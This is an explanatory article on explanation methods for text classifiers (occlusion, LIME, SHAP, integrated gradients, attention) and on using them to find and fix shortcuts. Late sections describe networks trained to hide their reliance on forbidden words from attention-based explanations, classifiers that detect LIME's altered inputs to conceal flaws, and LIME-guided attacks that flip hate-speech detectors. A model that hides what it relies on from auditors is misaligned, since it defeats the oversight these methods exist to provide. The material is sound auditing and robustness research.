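# Using explanation methods to find and fix weaknesses in text classifiers

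## How text classifiers fail and what explanation methods compute

A text classifier is a program that gives each text a label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam. Email providers use classifiers to filter junk, and online platforms use them to pick out abusive posts from far more messages than human moderators could read. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell why a network gave a post a particular label just by reading the millions of numbers inside it. Explanation methods estimate what in the input, or inside the model, produced a given decision. Researchers use them to find where a classifier goes wrong and then to harden it, which means changing its data, training or internals to make it more robust. Robustness is how well a classifier keeps its accuracy on edited or unfamiliar texts.

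### Why a good test score can hide a flaw

To build a classifier, developers collect texts and have people label them. Software splits each text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into an embedding (a list of numbers). The network combines the embeddings into one score, and a last step converts that score into a probability between 0 and 1, such as a 0.83 chance that a post is hateful. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the human labels. Because nobody gives the network a definition of hatefulness, it can learn any pattern that helps predict the labels.

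Developers then measure accuracy on a test set of texts that were not used in training. They usually pick these texts at random from the same collection as the training texts, so any oddities in the collection are likely to appear in both sets. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could sort them by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller), and all three rules would do equally well on a test set with the same layout. The network had learned position, and it did no better than guessing once the researchers moved the shapes. A shortcut is a rule like this one, which holds in the training data but not in the task itself.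 Collecting more data may not solve the problem, since even very large datasets usually allow many shortcuts.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the best-known case in text, a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94.0% of the test posts correctly, but one of the words it relied on was "Posting", a remnant of the message headers. The word occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. When the researchers tested the classifier on 819 web pages about each subject, its accuracy fell to 57.3%, where random guessing would give about 50%. They also trained a second version on posts from which they had removed many such words by hand. It scored lower on the newsgroup test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing between the two by newsgroup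 test score would have favored the one that did worse on the web pages.

### Three kinds of weakness

Some classifiers flag harmless texts, an error called a false positive, because of one word. The word is often a group identifier, meaning a name for a social group, such as "Muslim" or "gay", and is not hateful in itself. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) trained six detectors of hate or abuse from BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model, and ran them on sentences from a test suite called HateCheck. One detector, trained on tweets labelled for hate speech, flagged 78% of the neutral or positive sentences about Muslims and 2% of those about women. Across all six detectors, the rate ranged from 22% to 96% for sentences about Muslims and from 2% to 42% for those about women.

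Some false negatives are harmful texts that slip through after a small edit. An adversarial example is a text that someone has edited so that the classifier changes its label although the correct label stays the same, such as an insult with a digit in place of one letter. Classifiers that rely on shortcuts are easier to fool this way. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that BERT classifiers of film reviews largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a phrase like "3 out of 10". Changing the 3 to an 8 could probably change the predicted label, even with every complaint left in place. The hardest attacker to defend against is an adaptive one, who knows how the developers repaired the classifier and designs new edits to fool the repaired version.

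Accuracy can also fall just because the texts come from a different source than the training data, as in the drop from 94.0% to 57.3% on the religion web pages. Such texts are called out-of-domain, and texts from the same source are called in-domain.

One shortcut can cause all three problems. A detector that treats "Muslim" as a sign of hatred will flag a recipe for a Muslim holiday, miss abuse that avoids the word, and do badly on a forum where people discuss Islam every day. But the problems can also occur separately. A classifier may fail on a new forum because the slang is unfamiliar, even if it hasn't learned a shortcut. Someone who fixes the false positives therefore still has to test whether the classifier catches misspelled insults.

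### Occlusion

Most explanation methods for text give each word or token an attribution score, a number for its estimated contribution to the decision. Occlusion is the plainest way to get one. Take the word out, run the classifier again, and subtract:

score of word i = f(text) − f(text without word i)

where f is the probability of the label in question. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used a version that measures the proportional change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Their scores could come out negative, which means that the classifier does better without the word, and they used these cases to study errors. In the favourable review line "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", for example, the word "skip" scored −0.83.

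Suppose a hate-speech detector flags any text that scores above 0.5, and it scores the sentence "My Muslim neighbours baked bread for us" at 0.83. The sentence and the numbers in this example are invented.

| Word removed | Probability of "hateful" without it | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| My | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Muslim | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| neighbours | 0.86 | −0.03 |
| baked | 0.85 | −0.02 |
| bread | 0.84 | −0.01 |
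| for | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| us | 0.80 | 0.03 |

A developer can conclude that this is a false positive and that, in this sentence, it depends on "Muslim", because deleting that word takes the probability below the threshold and no other single deletion does. This is useful, but one sentence does not show how the detector treats other sentences with the word, or how it treats "Jewish" or "gay". The scores also do not show what in the training data gave the word its weight.

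Occlusion measures whether a word such as "Muslim" is necessary for the label, but a developer who worries about false positives mostly wants to know whether the word is sufficient, meaning that it would trigger the detector in almost any sentence. Balkır and colleagues estimated the two separately by having a language model fill gaps in hateful sentences with harmless wording. Necessity is roughly how often the label changes when the group's name is replaced, and sufficiency is how often the label stays the same when the name is kept and other words are replaced. For "Muslims", one of their abuse detectors had a necessity of 0.65 and a sufficiency of 0.82, and it flagged 78% of harmless mentions. Another had a necessity of 0.83 and a sufficiency of 0.41, and it flagged 22%. Ranking the two by necessity alone would therefore have wrongly identified the second as more prone to these false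 positives.

Deleting a word can also produce an unnatural sentence. "My neighbours baked bread for us" is normal English, so the score of 0.71 is fairly reliable, but "My Muslim baked bread for us" is not, and the detector's output there may partly reflect the strange grammar. A later variant, sampling and occlusion, averages over many replacements of the surrounding words. Occlusion also fails when either of two words is enough to keep the probability high. If the neighbours are "Muslim and Jewish", and the probability stays at 0.83 when either word is removed but falls to 0.12 when both are, each word gets a score of exactly zero.

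### LIME and SHAP

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, deals with this by removing many words at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it in the paper with the newsgroup experiment. It makes thousands of copies of the text, each with a random subset of words missing, and records the classifier's probability for every copy. It then fits a simple linear model to those results by choosing the weights w that minimise

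sum over copies z of: π(z) × (f(z) − w·z′)²

Here z′ is a row of ones and zeros marking which words the copy still contains. The copy's weight, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), shrinks as its distance D from the original text grows, and σ sets how quickly. LIME also caps the number of words that may have a non-zero weight, often at ten or fewer, to keep the result readable. The words' fitted weights are the attribution scores. LIME works on any classifier because it needs only the classifier's outputs.

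LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's behavior around one text, and no linear model will fit well if that behavior is sharply nonlinear. The copies of the text that LIME uses are also random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines the uncertainty in fitting LIME's linear model and concludes that users should not overlook it. In the tests by Balkır and colleagues, one detector flagged 78% of harmless mentions of Muslims, but LIME at its default settings gave "Muslims" an average score of −0.002 in hateful sentences. A developer relying on those scores would have had no reason to suspect the word.

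SHAP replaces LIME's rule-of-thumb weights with a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, originally a way to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the words as the players. For a text of M words, the score of word i is

φ(i) = sum over subsets S of the other words: [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

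where |S| is the number of words in S, and f(S) is the output one would expect knowing only the words in S. The fraction looks forbidding, but it does something simple. Imagine adding the words one by one in every possible order and noting each time how much the output moves when word i arrives; φ(i) is the average of those movements. For "Muslim and Jewish", with the rest of the sentence fixed, each word raises the probability by 0.71 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second, so each scores 0.355.

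The φ(i) scores plus a base value (the average output when no word is known) equal the classifier's actual output. The scores in the occlusion table sum to 0.69, which doesn't correspond to any meaningful quantity. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values combine adding up to the output with two other properties: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

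Computing SHAP scores exactly takes a lot of computation, because a text of just 20 words has 2²⁰ subsets, more than a million. In practice, SHAP estimates the scores from a sample. One common version, Kernel SHAP, runs the same kind of regression as LIME, with weights that recover the Shapley values. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that long texts remain computationally demanding. LIME and SHAP are still widely used for tasks such as sentiment analysis and misogyny detection, according to *PLEX* (2025), which proposes a faster alternative. SHAP's fair division of the score among words also doesn't show whether a word is sufficient for the prediction. For the two abuse detectors with false-positive rates of 78% and 22%, SHAP gave "Muslims" nearly identical average scores, 0.39 and 0.37.

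### Gradient methods

A developer with access to the network's internals can avoid most of those repeated runs. The gradient is the slope of the output: how much f would change for a tiny change in each number of a word's embedding. Multiplying the two gives the method called gradient times input:

score of word i = (gradient of f with respect to xᵢ) · xᵢ

where xᵢ is the embedding of word i and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the result as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. So this is a kind of cheap occlusion, which assumes that the slope at the actual text holds all the way down.

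Often it doesn't. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example in which the output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives x a score of zero, although x is responsible for the entire output. A classifier that is already very sure of its label can be in just this position. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline x′ and averages the slopes along the straight line from there to the real input:

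score i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average over α from 0 to 1 of: gradient of f at x′ + α(x − x′), with respect to xᵢ

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), and 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough to approximate them.

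For text, though, someone has to choose a neutral baseline, such as an all-zero embedding or a special mask token, and different choices can give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues supported integrated gradients with proofs that it alone satisfies certain reasonable requirements. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gave new support for uniqueness using four other sets of requirements. Even when the mathematics is sound, choosing between methods can be a matter of judgment. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 to 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

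Bastings and colleagues found such differences when they ran four methods on one film-review sentence and one BERT classifier. Gradient length gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer who suspected the classifier of judging films by the names in the review would have found evidence for or against that suspicion depending on the method.

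### The dispute over attention weights

Many networks contain an attention mechanism, which assigns weights to the tokens and uses them to mix the tokens' internal representations. Every prediction produces these weights, and they add up to one, so they resemble attribution scores. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the weights can be used that way in recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word. The weights agreed only weakly with gradient scores, with an average rank correlation of 0.37 on a film-review dataset, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Jain and Wallace also substituted quite different weights without changing the output. In one negative review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01.

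Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiment that swapped attention weights. They argued that a trained network computes its attention weights together with everything else, so inserting different weights by hand for one review at a time does not produce a rival model. They also held that attention may offer *an* explanation without being the only one. When they used attention weights to guide a simpler classifier of film reviews, the original weights gave an F1 score (a measure combining precision and recall) of 0.905 and weights from an adversarially trained network gave only 0.700, so the original weights contained useful information. On two news datasets, however, replacing attention with equal weights for all words made almost no difference, so attention can hardly explain anything there.

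Serrano and Smith (2019) took a middle position in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, finding that attention predicts importance, but noisily. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reviews a result that is more troubling for anyone looking for shortcuts, in which researchers trained networks to put little attention on forbidden words while still relying on them. For transformers, the design behind BERT and today's language models, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reports that attention alone did notably worse than SHAP or gradient methods at explaining text classifications. Attention weights are a poor choice for finding weaknesses when the alternatives take so little extra effort.

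### Faithful and plausible explanations

Because explanation methods often give different answers, we need a standard for judging them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two standards that people tend to confuse: faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model relied on, and plausibility, which is how well it matches what people regard as good reasons. Asking people whether the highlighted words look sensible measures only plausibility, as does comparing the highlights with rationales, the words that human annotators mark as the reason for a label.

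When debugging a classifier, a developer needs faithful explanations even if they are implausible. "Muslim" is a terrible reason to call a sentence about bread hateful, but if the detector really used that word, a faithful explanation will highlight it. A method that highlighted some rude word instead would look more plausible but be useless for debugging. However, an absurd explanation may also come from a fault in the method rather than the classifier, and Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could reliably distinguish the two cases.

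Agreement between explanation methods does not show that they are faithful. Xie (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, scored features inside GPT-2 Small, a small language model, on a sentiment task, and then intervened on those features to measure their effects. The attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but agreed poorly with the measured effects. The study covered one small model and scored internal features, not words, but methods that score words can also share errors if they are built on similar assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful, so they ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Researchers can measure faithfulness by planting known flaws in classifiers.

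### From explanation to repair

An attribution score is therefore best treated as grounds for a hypothesis. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of 15 studies, describes a cycle, often repeated several times, in which people see explanations and give feedback, and developers update the model. The cycle is safer if the developer states a hypothesis explicitly and tests it separately. For the bread sentence, the hypothesis might be that "Muslim" is nearly sufficient for the hateful label. If so, the detector should flag harmless sentences containing the word far more often than the same sentences with "Dutch" or "elderly" in its place. A developer can write a hundred such pairs and count how often each version is flagged. After the repair, the developer runs the pairs again, along with new pairs and sentences that really are hateful.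 The hateful sentences test whether the detector still takes group names into account, which it must do to distinguish hate speech from sentences like "I hate oranges."

Developers can repair a classifier by changing the training data, the training objective or the network's internals. They can change the data by adding harmless sentences that contain the troublesome word, correcting labels or deleting misleading words. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers with no training in machine learning to choose words to delete for the newsgroup classifier. Each worker looked at ten explained posts and marked words that seemed irrelevant, which took 3.6 minutes on average. When the software chose varied posts to show, about 200 words were deleted over three rounds. Accuracy on the religion web pages clearly rose, even though the workers did not know those pages existed.

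A repair to the objective adds a second term to the loss:

total loss = label loss + λ × sum over words of (attribution score − desired score)²

Explanation regularisation penalises a network during training when its attribution scores differ from the scores people want. The desired score might be zero for group identifiers or high for words in a rationale, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to getting the labels right. If the scores are unfaithful, meaning they do not track what the network relies on, training can lower the penalty without changing that reliance, much as the networks discussed earlier learned to give forbidden words little attention while still using them.

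Finally, developers can edit a model's internals by changing weights or switching off learned features that respond to the wrong things. (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni count switching off features as a change to training, because developers then retrain the network.) In very simple models, people can adjust a word's weight by hand. One study in the survey raised or lowered the weight by 20% at a time and got good results, but there was no clear reason for choosing 20%.

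Any repair needs to be tested on more than the sentences that prompted it. The survey describes "local decision pitfalls", in which fixes that each improve a single prediction make the classifier worse overall. The original test set can also make a good repair look harmful, because the shortcut that the repair removes still raises scores there. Cleaning the newsgroup data by hand lowered the score by 5.4 percentage points on the original test set but raised it by 11.7 on the web pages.

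## Testing explanation methods on classifiers with planted flaws

To test whether an explanation method can reveal a shortcut, researchers need a classifier with a known shortcut. Bastings and colleagues created such classifiers by planting made-up tokens in the training texts to give away the label. They confirmed that the classifiers had learned to rely on these tokens, then checked whether each explanation method ranked them first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, presents this protocol as important because human rationales alone cannot establish which tokens a classifier relies on.

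### Planting a shortcut

The procedure starts with an ordinary dataset, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. The researchers choose a rule, for instance that the token #0 means negative and #1 means positive. Neither token occurs in the original data. They copy randomly chosen reviews, insert one of the tokens at a random position in each copy, and label the copy according to its token, so a glowing review with #0 in it gets a negative label. The copies make the dataset 20% larger, a figure Bastings and colleagues did not tune. They wanted enough examples for the network to learn the rule, but not so many that it got worse at ordinary reviews.

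They then train one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another of the same design on the original. Both label a test set in which every text contains the shortcut. On these test sets, the BERT classifiers trained with the shortcut scored at least 99.7%, and the LSTMs, which are recurrent networks, scored at least 99.8%. Classifiers trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing, which shows that nothing else in the texts predicts the label. On the ordinary test sets, the planted shortcuts lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three kinds of shortcut, so a developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would not have noticed the flaw.

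The simplest shortcut is a single token that determines the label. In the token-in-context version, the tokens #0 and #1 determine the label only if a certain third token also appears. In the ordered-pair version, the text contains both #0 and #1, and the label depends on which comes first. These two-token rules resemble "3 out of 10" in a film review, where the 3 means little without the rest. The researchers also added one of the two tokens to some ordinary reviews without changing the labels, so that the classifier also saw the tokens in texts where they did not determine the label.

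### Scoring the rankings

Each explanation method ranks the tokens of every test text, and two measures compare that ranking with the tokens known to be planted. Precision at k is the share of the top k tokens that were planted, where k is the number of planted tokens (one or two). Mean rank is how far down the list one has to read, on average, to find all the planted tokens.

Take the invented text "the #1 acting was #0 wooden". Under the ordered-pair rule its label is positive, because #1 comes first. Two methods might rank its tokens like this:

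| Position | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | #1 | #1 |
| 2 | wooden | wooden |
| 3 | #0 | acting |
| 4 | acting | was |
| 5 | was | the |
| 6 | the | #0 |

Both methods rank one planted token in the top two, so both have a precision of 0.5. But method A has the whole shortcut in its top three positions, while method B ranks one of the planted tokens last, so their ranks are 3 and 6. A perfect ranking would have a precision of 1 and a rank of 2. The difference is trivial in a six-token sentence but matters in a long review. On one set of long reviews, LIME had a precision of 0.77 but a mean rank of 97, so a developer reading the top ten words would often have seen only half of the shortcut.

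### Results for BERT and the LSTM

Bastings and colleagues used three datasets. SST2 consists of film-review sentences of about 20 tokens, IMDB of film reviews about ten times as long, and Toxicity of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. Besides LIME, gradient times input and integrated gradients, they tested a simpler method, gradient length:

score of word i = √(sum of the squares of the numbers in the gradient of f with respect to xᵢ)

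This method measures how sensitive the output is to a word. The score is never negative, so it cannot show whether the word pushes towards the predicted label or away from it. Some researchers had considered the method unsuitable for that reason.

The table gives precision for one good configuration of each method. Each cell lists the values for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order.

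| Network and method | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |
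| LSTM, gradient length | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 1.00 / 0.67 / 0.79 | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.85 / 0.66 |

Gradient length was nearly perfect on BERT but poor on the LSTM, where it tended to find one token of a two-token rule and miss the other. Gradient times input did well on the LSTM and poorly on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this. LIME was close to the best method on single tokens in both networks, which makes it the safer choice for someone who cannot run such a test first. However, a method that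 scores well on single-token rules can still do poorly on two-token rules. On IMDB reviews, gradient times input's score on the LSTM fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the rule involved a second token.

Small choices within a method mattered about as much as the choice of method. Averaging the numbers in the gradient instead of taking its length lets positive and negative numbers cancel. On BERT, this lowered precision for the single token in SST2 from 0.99 to between 0.41 and 0.43. Bastings and colleagues blame averaging for the 12–13% accuracy that Pezeshkpour and colleagues reported on a similar task. For integrated gradients, precision depended heavily on the baseline. On BERT, with a single token planted in IMDB reviews, it was 0.99 with the mask token as baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with the padding token. Explaining the probability instead of the raw score it is computed from lowered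 precision on Toxicity from 0.70 to 0.28. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 barely helped, though it takes ten times the computation. LIME's precision on Toxicity rose from 0.67 with 100 altered copies of each comment to 0.98 with 1,000.

These results help a little in interpreting the film-review sentence in which gradient length scored "eastwood" highest and LIME scored it lowest. Both methods were good at finding single tokens in BERT's SST2 classifier, so it seems unlikely that either is simply wrong here. The two scores may be compatible, because a word that pushes strongly against the predicted label gets a large gradient length and a very negative LIME score. A developer could check this by replacing the name and seeing whether the predicted label's probability rises or falls.

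All the figures come from a single training run, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. The planted tokens are also easier targets than most real shortcuts, because they have no synonyms or other meanings and the clue is always present in the text. Xie tested inserted and deleted sentiment on GPT-2 Small, using pairs of sentences that differed in one known way. The attribution methods located inserted sentiment with an AUROC of 0.792 and deleted sentiment with an AUROC of 0.520, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a classifier treats the lack of a greeting as a sign of spam, for example, a method that scores the words in the message has nothing to highlight.

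### Later tests on language models

The ranking of methods on BERT did not carry over to newer language models, at least for gradient length. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested methods on subject-verb agreement, where the word that should matter most is known. When a model chooses between "is" and "are", the main reason should be the verb's subject. On the smaller of two BERT models, gradient length put the subject among the top two tokens in 78% of sentences. The figure was 59% on GPT-2 Small and 28% on Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, where random scores would give 24%. AttnLRP was the best method on Llama, at 88%. It passes the output score back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the numbers that produced it. A related method, ALTI-Logit, was best on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues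 could not explain why the model families differed so much.

Tests based on subject-verb agreement give weaker evidence than tests with a planted token, because agreement is not a shortcut and a model may have good reasons to use words other than the subject. The known answers can also be wrong. An earlier benchmark of this kind marked the first subject in each sentence as correct, even when it belonged to another verb. When Arras and colleagues fixed this, ALTI-Logit's score for ranking the subject on GPT-2 Small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81.

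Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, followed the original protocol more closely but planted a more natural shortcut. They inserted the names of real actors into IMDB reviews, so that one name went with positive labels and another with negative labels, and trained GPT-2 on the result. Although the names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, inserting the negative actor's name into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and inserting the positive actor's name into negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier misclassified every review with a misleading name. Accuracy on misleading reviews still fell by 4% when only 80% of the training reviews with a given name had the matching label.

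Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether explanation methods could tell the planted name from a random one. LIME separated the two better than integrated gradients did, as it had for single tokens on BERT. A new method, head-based token attribution, did about as well as LIME on AUROC and left a wider gap between the scores of planted and random names, which makes it easier to set a threshold. It finds the attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) whose output most favours one label, and traces that output back to the tokens the heads read. It needs one run of the network, whereas LIME used 3,000. But Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these same names, which gave it an advantage in this test. They also note that it may mislead when a model gathers the meaning of a whole sentence in its final full stop. They did not test gradient length.

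*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) provides less direct evidence. It planted rules to test six decision models and found that a version of SHAP based on log-odds had little advantage in ranking single triggers. Its main advantage was in detecting pairs that work together. LIME's rankings again depended on the number of samples. In one setting, rankings from smaller samples correlated at 0.62 to 0.79 with those from 1,024 samples.

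*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compared methods on Llama and Mistral models by blanking out words and measuring how the output changed, without planting any flaws. In an existing test of this kind, a word's attribution score sets the probability of keeping it, so a method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text and looks more faithful. The paper corrected this by making every method keep the same expected number of words, and then none was best overall at finding words that were sufficient for the output. A developer working with a recent model would do better to plant a shortcut in it and test the methods on it than to assume the BERT results apply.

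### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Unlike someone who planted a token, a developer usually does not know what to look for, and may be reading explanations of texts that do not contain the shortcut. Work on images shows how much knowing about the flaw matters. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) found that attribution methods could identify a classifier's reliance on a planted background. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examined what happens when nobody has told the user about the flaw.

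They trained image classifiers, including one that estimated age from X-rays of hands, to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They also trained normal versions that ignored these features. When the image contained the tag, attribution maps for the flawed classifier highlighted it, but the maps mostly failed to highlight the blur. The maps for normal classifiers often highlighted the tag too, although those classifiers did not use it, so a developer could wrongly conclude that a normal classifier was flawed. On X-rays without a tag, the flawed classifier's maps gave no clear sign of the flaw. For most methods, these maps were only weakly similar to the normal classifier's, scoring 0.35 to 0.39 on a scale where identical images score 1, but a developer would have no normal version to compare with.

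Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. With no explanation, the median rating for a flawed classifier was 4. With attribution maps it was 3, which is lower but not low enough to keep a classifier out of service. That median was the same whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The only group that clearly rejected the flawed classifier, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined beforehand.

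*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation on that task. Some shortcuts may also be easier to spot in text than in images, because a highlighted word such as "Posting" is readable and looks out of place. But highlighting single words will not make a shortcut obvious if it is something like sentence length or writing style, the textual equivalent of a blurred background.

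Another approach is to generate suspicions automatically and test each one. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes one such method. The researchers gave a language model batches of training texts without their labels and asked it for surface patterns, each written as a line of code that is true or false for any text. Their software kept the patterns that were associated with a particular label in both one part of the data and a held-out part. Another language model then edited texts to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and the researchers measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. This last step is necessary because a pattern can predict the label in the data without the classifier using it. In a dataset of sentence pairs, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second was strongly associated with contradiction,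 but neither of the two networks they tested relied on it.

On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the procedure produced ten patterns. They covered six of the eight social groups marked in the dataset, missing only "male" and "female", although the software never saw the group labels. By comparison, the ten single words most associated with a label were all insults. When Ravuru and Srivastava used nine of the patterns to rebalance the data and retrain BERT's last layer, the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of group and label rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study that used hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%. The method can find only shortcuts that someone can write as a simple true-or-false rule, which excludes most shortcuts based on topic or style. It also depends on the quality of the edits. In a check of 100 edits to sentence pairs,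 94 had kept the correct label.

### Classifiers trained to hide a feature

All these tests assume that nobody has tried to make the explanations misleading. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained the networks mentioned earlier to mislead by putting little attention on forbidden words while still relying on them. This training reduced accuracy surprisingly little. People who saw the attention weights of a classifier biased against gender minorities believed that it did not rely on gender.

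Other explanation methods can be fooled in similar ways. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) argues that this is true of gradient-based methods. LIME and SHAP depend on altered texts that often look unnatural, so a dishonest developer could train a classifier to detect those texts and hide its flaw on them. A method that scores well on planted shortcuts could still be fooled, because the test covers only classifiers that nobody trained to evade it.

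A developer debugging their own classifier has little reason to fear deliberate deception, although explanation regularisation can hide a feature by accident. The danger is greater for an outside auditor who has to judge a company's classifier from explanations the company supplies. That auditor should ask for access to the classifier itself, which allows tests that don't need attribution scores, such as swapping "he" and "she" in ordinary texts.

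## Using LIME to choose which words to change in hate-speech detectors

Attribution scores can help an auditor choose which words to change when they don't already suspect a particular weakness, such as sensitivity to gender. If LIME attributes a "hateful" label mostly to one word, changing that word is more likely to flip the label than changing a word at random. Kumbam, Syed and colleagues (2025) used LIME this way to attack hate-speech detectors in *Exploiting Explainability to Design Adversarial Attacks and Evaluate Attack Resilience*. They also defined measures of a detector's explainability and robustness, and claimed a trade-off between the two in the study's 2023 preprint.

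### The attack

Kumbam and colleagues used two datasets and three kinds of network: an LSTM, a CNN (a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the text to pick out short phrases) and DistilBERT. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT and, like BERT, learns from a large amount of general text before it is trained to detect hate speech. The researchers left out texts longer than 100 characters, or roughly 16 English words.

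The researchers measured each network's accuracy on the original texts and used LIME to find the words that most influenced its decisions. Then they edited those words, trying to preserve the meaning, and measured accuracy again. The preprint ranks DistilBERT first, the LSTM second and the CNN third.

Chiang and Lee (2022) note in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* that most attacks that replace words with synonyms already rank the words by importance and change the top ones. Kumbam and colleagues' contribution was to use the scores from an explanation method both to guide the attack and to grade the classifier.

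In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) sort attacks on text classifiers into four types by how they change the text: replacing words with synonyms, misspelling words, adding or removing words, and paraphrasing whole sentences. Misspellings preserve the meaning as long as readers can work out the intended word. Replacing words with synonyms is also meant to preserve the meaning, but often changes it.

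### Three measures

The preprint defines its measures as follows:

degree of explainability = share of words whose LIME score is above the standard deviation of the scores

adversarial robustness = accuracy under attack ÷ accuracy before the attack

attack resilience = adversarial robustness ÷ degree of explainability

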